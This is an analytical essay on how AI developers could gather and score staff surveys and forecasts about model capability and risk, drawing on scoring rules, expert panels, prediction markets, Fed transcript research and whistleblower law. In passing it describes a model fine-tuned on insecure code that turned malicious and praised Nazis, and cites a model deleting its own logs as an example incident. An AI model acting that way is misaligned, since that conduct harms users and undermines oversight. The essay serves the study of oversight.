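The difference can arise without anyone exaggerating. A researcher might spend five days with an AI on tasks that would have taken ten days without it, and another five building dashboards that would have taken forty days but are worth only as much to her project as four days of ordinary work. She has done fifty days' work in ten, so she is five times as fast. The value of her work has risen from ten days' worth to fourteen, a factor of 1.4. METR thinks value is closer to what matters for the pace of AI research, and that speed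 will usually overstate it.

People may also misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly assigned whether 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI tools on each of their tasks. The developers took about 19% longer with the tools, but estimated afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster, an error of roughly 40 percentage points. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the trial's measure of their effect is now mostly of historical interest. The trial is harder to replace as evidence of how well developers judge that effect, because METR knows of no other study that compared a survey and an experiment on the same people with the same metric.

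METR ran another trial in late 2025, but such trials are becoming harder to run and interpret. People choose different tasks when they have AI, so it is unclear which tasks to compare. As AI improves, asking people to work without it also becomes more expensive. Surveys have tended to show larger gains than experiments, but most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so progress in AI could explain part of the gap.

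METR's own survey has weaknesses too. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and it recruited others through its staff's networks. It looked closely at seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. That knowledge may have made them better calibrated or led them to overcorrect.

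Developers can compare self-reports with records of what people did. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher used a language model to estimate, from 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff, how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which the researcher treats as a soft upper bound, with the true productivity gain substantially lower. In July, METR (2026) used code output to estimate the uplift of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate was 2.33 to 2.66 times in one version of the calculation, which assumed that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code. METR warned that this could be too high if AI writes wordier code or if much of the extra code is barely useful. Neither method depends on anyone's memory, but like surveys,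 neither measures the value of the work well.

A developer that wants to track how much its own research is speeding up can still learn from a survey. METR recommends defining the central question in terms of value and asking managers or people who study productivity, who may have a more grounded view than someone judging their own work. It would also like the same questions to be used inside the major AI companies, and the same people to be surveyed repeatedly. Their forecasts of the next year's gains could then be compared with the gains they report at the end of it.

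None of this shows whether staff overestimate or underestimate a model's ability to replace a colleague. People who overrate an AI's help might also overrate its ability to do a colleague's job, which would make their "unlikely" more reassuring. But they might know today's version well and still fail to foresee what better scaffolding would add. METR's trial didn't measure either tendency.

### Breadth, dissent and missing reasons

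A survey reaches people whom a Responsible Scaling Officer might never talk to, and it gives a maintenance engineer's answer the same weight as a senior researcher's. It also records disagreement. Without Anthropic's survey, outsiders could not have known that two people there at first thought Opus 4.6 could already do an entry-level researcher's job.

The outsider still doesn't know what those two had seen. They might have watched the model finish a month of work unaided or misread the question, and the count would be the same. Anthropic's summary of written comments provides a little of the missing detail. Several respondents thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job and sometimes finished a week of an L4's work in less than a day with some human help. They also thought its poor grasp of context and the limits of its tools would take significant effort to fix. Those comments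 are better evidence of how close the model was than the counts of 11, 3 and 2.

A simple survey answer also doesn't show how sure the respondent is. One person may have spent six weeks trying to hand over a whole project and be nearly certain that the model can't do it, while a colleague is guessing after two afternoons. Asking for percentages and hours of use recovers some of this information. Interviews can recover more, and they are feasible for a developer. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how AI was changing their work, conducted 53 in-depth interviews and examined usage data. A smaller effort might be enough for a safety threshold. The developer could ask everyone who gives a worrying answer to write a paragraph on what they saw, ask an equal number of the others for the most impressive thing the model has done for them, and publish both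 sets.

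## Collecting staff forecasts that can be scored

A percentage on a survey shows how confident an employee is, but not whether that confidence deserves any weight. Outsiders can check this if the employee also gives probabilities for events that will soon happen or fail to happen. If someone gives 10% to each of 20 events and nine of them happen, outsiders should discount that person's other percentages too. Someone whose 10% events happen about a tenth of the time is well calibrated, which gives outsiders some reason to take seriously that person's probabilities for things nobody can check.

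### The procedure

1. Choose questions that will resolve within months. An outside evaluator may or may not report a dangerous behaviour that the system card omits. The company will log some number of incidents in the 90 days after release. A test that nobody has run yet will have a result. Outsiders should pick some of the questions, because staff could build a fine record on ones with obvious answers.

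2. Fix the resolution criteria: the source that will settle each question, the date, the cut-off, and who decides disputes. This is harder than it looks. In a forecasting pilot, METR (2025) wanted to ask about a threefold acceleration of AI progress. With experts' help it defined this through the growth of "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. Some forecasters' written reasons still suggested that they had understood the concepts differently. Staff who classify incidents should not forecast how many there will be.

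3. Collect a probability and a written reason from each person privately, before anyone discusses the questions.

4. Circulate the numbers and reasons without names, then discuss the largest disagreements.

5. Collect private probabilities again, and keep the first set.

6. Combine them. The choice of average matters when a minority is worried. If eleven people say 1% and five say 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 16%, so the developer should report both.

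7. Publish the exact questions and every forecast from both rounds before the first question resolves. Each forecaster can have a pseudonym that stays the same from one model to the next.

8. Score every question, including any that became embarrassing, and compare the scores with a simple baseline, such as how often the same thing happened with earlier models.

### Why honest reporting gives the best expected score

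Two scores are common, and a lower number is better in both. Let $p$ be the reported probability, and let $x$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is $(p-x)^2$. The logarithmic score is $-\ln p$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ and reports $p$. The expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

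The forecaster's report affects only the first term, which is smallest when $p=q$. The expected logarithmic score is $-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$. Its slope, $-q/p+(1-q)/(1-p)$, is zero only at $p=q$, so an honest report again gives the lowest expected score. Statisticians call scores with this property proper scoring rules.

Some sensible-looking scores don't reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. If the developer used the plain distance between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $x$, a forecaster who believed the probability was $q$ would have an expected score of $q+p(1-2q)$, and someone who believed 70% would do best by reporting 100%. Giving a prize only to the top scorer also undermines honest reporting, because a forecaster can improve the odds of coming first by gambling on extreme answers.

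Even a proper score gives employees only a weak incentive to report honestly when probabilities are low. An employee who thinks an event has a 5% chance but reports 1% worsens their expected Brier score by 0.0016. The expected penalty under the logarithmic score is larger, about 0.04, which makes it the better choice for questions about danger. But a forecast of 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, so the developer should set a minimum forecast, such as 0.1%. The incentive from either score will not outweigh an employee's worry about what a manager will think.

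In the example below, three employees forecast three events. The first event comes from the claims about Mythos Preview set out earlier, where the officer predicted that the model would complete at most 10 of 20 research assignments in a July test. All the numbers are invented.

| | Ines | Karl | Ruth | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model completes 11 or more assignments (did not happen) | 10% | 2% | 40% | 17% |
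| Outside evaluator reports a dangerous behaviour missing from the system card (happened) | 30% | 5% | 60% | 32% |
| Company logs more than five incidents in 90 days (happened) | 60% | 90% | 50% | 67% |
| Mean Brier score | 0.220 | 0.304 | 0.190 | 0.203 |
| Mean logarithmic score | 0.61 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Karl had the best forecast on two of the three questions, but his total score was the worst because he was confidently wrong about the evaluator. Answering 50% every time would have given him a Brier score of 0.25. The simple average of the three people's forecasts scored better than two of them did. It can never score worse than the average of their individual scores, which here is 0.238.

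Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's forecasting. Events correctly given a 5% probability still happen one time in 20, so Karl may have been unlucky. A developer needs dozens of resolved questions per person, which will usually take several model releases.

### Panels and weights

Steps 3 to 6 follow a long tradition of expert panels. The Delphi method dates from the 1950s, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified version of Delphi whose users do not aim for consensus. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), they use discussion to resolve ambiguous language, promote critical thinking and share evidence.

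In the IDEA protocol, each person estimates a quantity, such as an incident count, by giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. Letting people state their own confidence is supposed to reduce overconfidence. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on questions about natural resource management. Pooled judgments almost always beat those of individuals, and the discussion round further improved individuals' judgments.

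Averaging gives Karl as much influence as Ruth. Roger Cooke's classical model instead weights people by their performance on calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. Experts answer each question with a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The model treats an expert's stated probabilities as a statistical hypothesis and measures how well they fit the true answers. If an expert's 90% ranges miss on five of ten questions, the fit is very poor, because well-calibrated ranges would miss five or more only about once in 600 sets of ten questions. An expert's weight rises with this measure of fit, called statistical accuracy, and with narrower ranges. Anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off can receive a weight of zero.

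Past studies give some support to this approach. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviewed 33 applications from 2006 to March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, and the performance-weighted combinations were more accurate and more informative overall than equally weighted ones. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that performance weighting improved point predictions by 58% over averaging the experts' medians. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights gave a 29% improvement, so a good part of the benefit came from asking for ranges.

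Cooke helped write both evaluations of his own method. Critics have raised substantive objections to it. The true answers to the target questions seldom become known, so analysts mostly have to test the weights on held-back calibration questions. For a single best estimate, equal weights often do about as well as performance weights, which are better mainly at describing uncertainty. An expert's past performance also may not persist.

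Calibration questions should resemble the real ones, but a developer's staff already know many results from earlier models. The developer could set aside some unpublished test results for calibration questions and recruit forecasters who haven't seen them. Until it has a few dozen such questions, adjustments to the forecasters' weights would mostly reflect luck. It should report the equally weighted forecast as the main figure, with the performance-weighted one beside it.

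Researchers have already run panels of this kind on AI risk. In the *Mapping AI Benchmark Data* study, cybersecurity experts looked at the hardest task from Cybench, a set of security problems, that a hypothetical model could solve. They estimated the probability that a cybercrime group using that model would successfully develop and deploy malware. Repeating the question with harder tasks produced a mapping from benchmark performance to risk.

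Such panels take a lot of work. For a single risk model, covering ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asked each expert for 50 sets of estimates with reasons, and it reports that two rounds take weeks or months. *Scalable Delphi* explores replacing the panel with language models. That would take less work, but it would defeat the purpose of a staff forecast, which is to draw on the experience of people who have used the AI model.

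### How well experts foresee AI results

Forecasts are worth collecting only if experience with AI helps people to predict it. The evidence is mixed.

In 2025 Owain Evans, who directs the nonprofit TruthfulAI, and his colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code, which the team called emergent misalignment. Before publishing, the team gave researchers who didn't know the results a long list of possible outcomes, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Evans reports, in remarks quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, that the researchers found the real outcomes highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler.

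Mixing real outcomes with plausible alternatives is a good design because respondents can't easily tell which answer interests the organisers. It also guards against hindsight, which matters here because a number of people said online after publication that the result was obvious. But respondents rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities, so their answers can't be scored. Evans himself called it "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*.

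In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected predictions they could score by showing 25 natural language processing researchers pairs of research ideas from published papers. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority vote picked the idea that had worked better in 48.9% of 45 pairs, no better than chance. With so few pairs, the panels' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. Individuals agreed with their panel's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random. Participants spent about nine minutes on each prediction, whereas insiders have weeks with a model, so the study may understate what insiders can do.

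Experts may at least know which questions they can't answer. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of experiments in the natural sciences, reports that human experts were right about 80% of the time on questions they considered feasible to answer without an experiment, and about 5% of the time on those they considered infeasible. A developer's form could also ask staff whether they consider each question feasible to answer without an experiment, and the developer could then report the two groups of forecasts separately.

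The direction of experts' errors also varies. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 people about a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with access to mid-2025 language models would complete the three core tasks. The actual figure was 5.2%, compared with 6.6% for novices with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. Virologists had the highest median forecast, at 40%. Superforecasters, people with a general record of accurate predictions, were closest, at 16%. The groups were small, but the result is a reason not to assume that subject experts will make the best forecasts.

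By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress on three well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Outsiders therefore can't apply a standard correction, such as assuming that insiders always underrate their models.

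Skill on one kind of question may also not carry over to another. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had five AI models predict how 269 proposed changes would affect the scores of machine-learning programs. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes. Its predictions shared about half their variance with the outcomes overall, but 94% on one task and 39% on another. All five models underestimated large changes. The study had no human forecasters, so it provides no direct evidence about staff, but a developer could easily collect such predictions as a baseline. Employees' forecasts add little if they are no more accurate than those of a model that has read the same documents.

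### Betting inside companies

Prediction markets are another way to combine staff forecasts. Employees trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price is a running estimate of the event's probability. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, examined markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous materials company and found that prices were well calibrated. At Ford, the market's predictions of weekly vehicle sales had a 25% lower mean squared error than the forecasts of the company's experts. Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) quotes a p-value of 0.104 for that comparison, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

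Traders in Google's prediction markets overestimated the chances of outcomes that were good for the company. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that this optimism was stronger among new hires and on days when Google's stock was rising. People who sat within a few feet of each other also traded alike, so sixteen forecasts from one floor may contain much less information than sixteen independent ones. The biases generally shrank over time, as experienced traders bet against them.

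Optimism could make forecasts at an AI developer too high or too low. Staff who are proud of a model may overrate its abilities, while staff who trust their employer may expect too few incidents. Cowgill noted, in a comment posted by the blogger Chris Masse, that the Google study measured confidence in the employer's prospects and had not yet examined bets about people's own day-to-day jobs. Confidence in one's own work matters more when staff forecast whether a safeguard they built will hold.

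Forecasts can also change the events they predict. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes a hire that had been a quarterly objective for six quarters. Employees bet heavily that the company would miss the goal again. In response, executives "made some hard decisions" and completed the hire on time, so those employees lost their bets. A safety team will likewise score badly if its forecast of many incidents leads the developer to prevent them. The developer can reduce this problem by asking what will happen if it makes no further changes, and cancelling the question if it does make changes.

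### Events that will not resolve

The most important judgments often concern events that are rare, far off, or impossible to recognise with certainty. For example, waiting will not settle whether, in April, Mythos Preview was "close" to replacing researchers.

Forecasts of low probabilities are nearly impossible to score. The biology and biosecurity experts in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gave a median annual risk of 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. If a year passes without such an epidemic, forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% earn Brier scores of 0.000009 and 0.000225. Both scores look excellent, though one forecast is five times the other. A forecaster would need about 300 independent events rated at 1%, none of which happened, to show with 95% confidence that such events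 happen no more than 1% of the time.

One remedy is to forecast a proxy, a nearer event that bears on the distant one. Parry and colleagues used the laboratory trial as a proxy. They asked people for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. They later asked how that probability would change under various results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of novices with language models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. After learning the real results of the first trial, 26 of 65 people lowered their outbreak forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

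Forecasts of the trial result can be scored, but how that result bears on the risk of an outbreak remains a judgment. Knowing who had predicted the trial best also didn't help much in estimating that risk, because those forecasters gave a median of 0.18%, which is close to the whole group's 0.3% given how widely people disagreed.

Outsiders can still check whether an insider's probabilities are consistent. Suppose an employee gives a 5% chance that a model is over a threshold, a 20% chance that it will complete 11 or more of the 20 assignments, and a 30% chance that it is over the threshold if it completes that many. These answers contradict each other, because the last two imply at least a 6% chance (0.20 × 0.30) that the model is over the threshold. Asking for such conditional probabilities beforehand also records how much an unwelcome result should change the employee's estimate.

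### Scoring answers against colleagues' predictions

The other remedy does without an outcome altogether. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, introduced by Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks people for their own answer and for the percentage of colleagues who will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

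$$\text{score for an answer} = \ln\frac{\text{share who gave it}}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares}}$$

A second component rewards accurate predictions of colleagues' opinions. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so those who hold a view tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than those who don't.

Suppose the question is whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Employees who think it could expect 30% of their colleagues to say yes, and those who think it couldn't expect 11%. If 30% do say yes, the predictions for "yes" have a geometric mean of about 15%, so "yes" scores +0.70 and "no" scores −0.17. If only 11% say yes, "yes" scores −0.11 and "no" scores +0.03. Each group therefore expects its honest answer to score better, even though employees who would say yes expect to be in the minority.

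The guarantee requires people to believe that others are answering honestly and to start from shared assumptions about how opinions are distributed. The original proof also assumes a very large group, far larger than a survey of 16. If everyone agrees to answer "no" and to predict that 100% will answer "no", they all score zero and nobody is penalized. Most importantly, the method rewards sincerity rather than accuracy, so a group with a shared blind spot can give sincere answers that are all wrong.

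MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* lists applications to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts. The extra question, which asks employees to predict their colleagues' answers, takes a few seconds and could be useful to a developer internally. It gives a sceptical outsider much less evidence than a proxy does, because the outsider can watch a proxy resolve, whereas a truth-serum score depends entirely on employees' answers and their predictions of one another's answers.

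### Belief without the reasons

A forecast records how strongly an insider believes something, which Anthropic's "<50%" box did not. Forecasts made over several releases also build a track record that outsiders can score without seeing the model. But a forecast leaves out most of the insider's reasons. Written rationales record some of them, though a good score doesn't show that the forecaster was right for the reasons given.

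Some questions cannot appear on the form because their wording might disclose an unreleased technique or because nobody has imagined the behaviour. Evans and his colleagues could list praise for Hitler as a possible outcome only because they had already seen it.

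## How being observed changes what staff report

What employees write in surveys and forecasts may differ from what they believe. Someone who thinks a model is dangerous may understate the danger because a manager will read the answer, or overstate it because a regulator will. Both temptations grow as outsiders come to rely on the answers.

### Pressures in both directions

Many employees of AI developers own shares in the company. If staff find that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the company may delay the release and its shares may lose value, so share ownership favours reassuring answers about risk. It can also favour inflated answers about capability, because investors will pay more for a company whose model can nearly replace a researcher. Anthropic's threshold question concerned both risk and capability, so it is hard to say which way share ownership would have pushed the answers.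 Loyalty somewhat more clearly favours reassuring answers, because staff who believe their employer is more careful than its rivals may feel that a delay would only help a less careful rival.

Employees who fear retaliation shift what they report towards their manager's opinion. In most teams this probably makes their reports more reassuring, but on a safety team led by a pessimist it makes them reluctant to say the model is fine. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, found that accountability can lead them to emphasise information acceptable to the group they answer to, which is not always the most accurate information.

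In a lawsuit, the other side can demand internal documents through a process called discovery. If an engineer had put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% on a form, that form could help show that the company knew of the danger. The company therefore has reason to prefer that staff raise such concerns aloud, but the engineer may prefer to write them down, since a written warning is good protection against blame later.

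Staff who fear being misquoted mostly respond by giving vaguer answers. A researcher may estimate a 5% chance that a model could help someone build a weapon, given certain tools and no safeguards, and later see the 5% in a headline without those conditions. Vague answers don't necessarily bias the average estimate, but they give outsiders less information.

Staff who know that their answers will decide a launch have a reason to give whatever answer gets the outcome they want, instead of what they believe. Suppose the company will delay a release if five reviewers' average estimate of some risk exceeds 10%, and all five believe the risk is 8%. A reviewer who considers 8% unacceptable can report 30%, which raises the average to 12.4% and stops the launch. A reviewer who wants the release to go ahead can likewise understate the risk. The median would stay at 8% in both cases, but using it would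 also hide the higher estimates of a minority who were sincerely worried.

### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The best evidence on how disclosure affects candour comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. From the 1970s, staff taped the committee's meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were erased afterwards. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members then assumed that the public would eventually read everything they said. Because the news came as a surprise, economists can compare how the same people talked before and after it.

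Meade and Stasavage (2004), in *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent*, found that once members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee expected their debates to be published, they became less willing to disagree openly with the interest rate that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, proposed. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, counted the disagreements using data that Meade (2005) had compiled. Voting members voiced 48 dissents in 325 stated opinions (15%) over the 32 meetings from 1989 to 1992, and 27 in 320 (8%) over the 32 meetings from 1994 to 1997. Dissenting votes fell from 35 to 13. A quieter economy doesn't seem to explain the change, because the committee moved interest rates ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one.

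Some of the disagreement may have moved to private discussions before the formal meeting. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would have this effect, and that members would use the meeting only to announce their positions. Laurence Meyer, who joined the Fed's Board of Governors in 1996, later described Monday discussions among the governors as "a much truer give-and-take" than the official meeting the next day. The presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks, who also sit on the committee, did not attend the Monday discussions. This fits the counts of voiced dissents, which fell from 17 to 5 among governors but only from 31 to 22 among presidents. But Meyer arrived after 1993, so his account cannot show that the private discussions were new.

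Lähner (2014), in *Inconsistent voting behavior in the FOMC*, tracked how often members argued against the chairman's rate and then voted for it. Such votes made up 7.1% of the total before November 1993 and 4.5% from then until the end of 2008. The fall more likely means that some members stopped arguing against the chairman's rate than that they began to vote as they argued, because dissenting votes also became rarer in the years that Swank and colleagues counted.

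Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to measure what members talked about in the four years before and the four years after the change. The meetings became more scripted and more technical. In the policy debate, the average member spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer statements. Members also asked 29% fewer questions and cited 45% more numbers.

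A simple comparison of this kind could pick up other changes, such as the Fed's decision to start lightly editing the transcripts. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with veterans, reasoning that newcomers have more of a reputation to build. Each meeting had two main parts. In the first, members gave prepared views on the economy. Newcomers responded to disclosure by citing more data and covering more topics in this part than veterans did. In the second, members reacted to a rate Greenspan had just proposed. Relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, newcomers cut their statements by about a third and their questions by about half, and kept closer to the group's topics.

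The evidence for extra preparation is stronger than the evidence for conformity. Hansen and colleagues used the topics each member discussed to estimate that member's chance of dissenting. Newcomers' estimated chance of not dissenting rose by only 3.5% relative to veterans', and the average across all members did not change significantly. When they applied the same method to Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent, the difference between newcomers and veterans was not significant. Hansen and colleagues think the benefits of preparation were at least as large as the harm from conformity, because newcomers' topics had more influence on what colleagues, especially Greenspan, later discussed. That interpretation is reasonable, although influential remarks are not necessarily candid.

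Disclosure probably inhibits staff at an AI company more than it inhibits Fed committee members. A Fed governor can serve for up to 14 years, and the committee's transcripts are published after five years. An engineer can be fired at short notice, and the company could publish survey results within weeks. However, committee members spoke under their own names, whereas a company can publish survey totals without individual answers.

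Newcomers' remarks at the Fed became more varied when they gave prepared views, and more cautious when they had to respond to the chairman. This lesson seems to carry over to AI developers, who should therefore collect written answers before any senior person has stated a view on the model.

### When having to justify a judgment improves it

Psychologists have studied the same problem in the laboratory. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large literature on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. In an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and don't feel pressed to defend what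 they have already said or done.

*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) describes an experiment on how people respond to being held accountable under different conditions. The theory behind it predicts that people who know their audience's views will shift towards them, while people who don't will anticipate objections and think more flexibly. It also predicts that people who have already committed themselves to a position will put most of their effort into defending it.

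Employees of an AI developer usually know what their employer hopes to hear, and the slanted heading on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 survey made this even clearer. Many will also have told colleagues what they think of a model weeks before anyone surveys them. A developer could come closer to the helpful conditions by telling staff early in testing that they will later explain their view to an outside reviewer whose opinion they can't guess. Staff have to consider the reviewer competent because, according to the review, people who see an audience as illegitimate may assert their views more vigorously or stop trying.

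Tetlock also describes people who shift their views towards an audience's and shift back once the audience has gone. A developer could measure this by randomly assigning half its staff to answer under their names and half to answer anonymously. With 20 people in each group and about a fifth giving the worrying answer, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so only a very large effect would be detectable. With 200 in each group, it would be 4 points.

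### Confidential reporting in aviation

Pilots have an even stronger reason to keep quiet, because they can lose their licence for honestly reporting a mistake. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly escaped a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

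The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US pilots, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA, which has no power over them, to collect the reports. NASA's analysts can phone the person who filed a report to clear up details. They then remove anything that identifies the person and send back the part of the form with their name on it. The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents and crimes. It also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the pilot reported them within ten days.

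The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received well over a million reports. They are good evidence that a hazard exists but poor evidence of how common it is, because nobody knows what share of incidents pilots report. NASA, which runs the system, warns against using the reports to estimate rates. A similar system for AI would have the same limitation, so it could not replace a survey.

An AI developer could copy the short period in which an analyst can question the reporter before deleting their name. The anonymity and the protection from penalties would be harder to copy. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft into the same airports, so an unnamed report could have come from any of them, but a detailed account of how an unreleased model behaved in one experiment may reveal that its author belongs to a team of three. The FAA could waive the penalty that pilots feared, whereas no regulator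 can promise an engineer a promotion or protect the value of her shares.

Pilots also mostly report events, such as a wrong altitude or a misheard instruction. Such a system works well for a report like "The model deleted its own logs on Tuesday", but not for a judgment like "I don't think this model is close to replacing me", which gives an analyst no incident to ask about.

### Nguyen's argument about presentable reasons

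The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks that being watched can damage an expert's reasoning as well as what the expert says. In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2021), he argues that many expert reasons make sense only to people with the same training. Experts who must justify themselves to everyone else can act on their real reasons and invent others for the public, a danger that the philosopher Onora O'Neill had pointed out earlier. Or they can restrict themselves to reasons the public will accept, and the public then loses some of the expertise it wanted. One of his examples is rating charities by how little they spend on overheads. Any donor can understand that figure, but it doesn't show how much good a charity does.

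If Nguyen is right, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who must defend decisions in a system card, will lean on whatever evidence looks best there. A count of 0 of 16 staff looks more objective than six weeks of watching a model fail, though it may be worse evidence. The Fed studies don't refute Nguyen, because members who cite 45% more numbers may have prepared better, as Hansen and colleagues believe, or may have replaced their real reasons with ones that read well in a transcript. Newcomers also became more influential, which modestly favours better preparation as the explanation.

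Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption and bias, but argues that it has drawbacks even when it works. He does not conclude that experts should work in secret. For AI developers, whose staff have a financial interest in how their models are judged, the benefits of transparency may well outweigh the drawbacks.

Another reply is that his argument applies to non-expert audiences. An evaluator who has spent years testing models can follow reasons that a newspaper reader would not understand, and can then tell the public whether those reasons were good. Forecasts are another option, because outsiders can score a probability without asking for the reasons behind it.

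Nguyen's argument also assumes that the hidden reasons are worth protecting. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about intuition, set two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to learn from, and the person must have had the chance to learn it through feedback. An engineer who gives a model tasks every day soon learns which ones it does badly, so her judgment about that deserves some respect. But she has had almost no feedback on her sense that no model will replace a senior researcher within three months, so Nguyen's argument gives much less reason to shield that judgment from outsiders' questions.

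### Contracts, law and people who spoke out

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. People who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, had expected to give up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision. The company dropped it and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it.

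The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks they were worried about were not yet regulated. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

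California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids developers of the largest models to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk or use contracts to silence them. This protects employees who work on assessing or managing critical safety incidents and have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also give them a way to report anonymously within the company. In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026.

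These laws do much less to protect employees who answer a survey than those who report a danger. An employee who ticks "likely within 3 months" has not identified a specific danger, and California's act does not list journalists or outside research groups among the recipients to whom disclosures are protected. A developer could fill these gaps by contract, promising that survey answers will not affect pay or promotion and exempting them from every confidentiality and non-disparagement clause.

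Some staff have spoken openly anyway, often when they resigned. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a resignation letter warning that the world was in peril. That same week Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced her departure in a *New York Times* essay criticising the company for introducing advertising to ChatGPT. Neither told outsiders much about what a particular model could do. People who resign in public are also a poor sample of the staff, since they are likely to be more worried than colleagues who stay. Current employees can be frank too, as Sam McCandlish was about Anthropic's redactions, but he is a co-founder and has less to fear than a new hire would.

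### Comparing the remedies

An outside body that runs the survey and keeps the names protects staff from their employer, which is the main thing most of them fear. But a judge can order that body to hand over whatever it still holds, so it should destroy the names on a date fixed in advance, once any follow-up is over.

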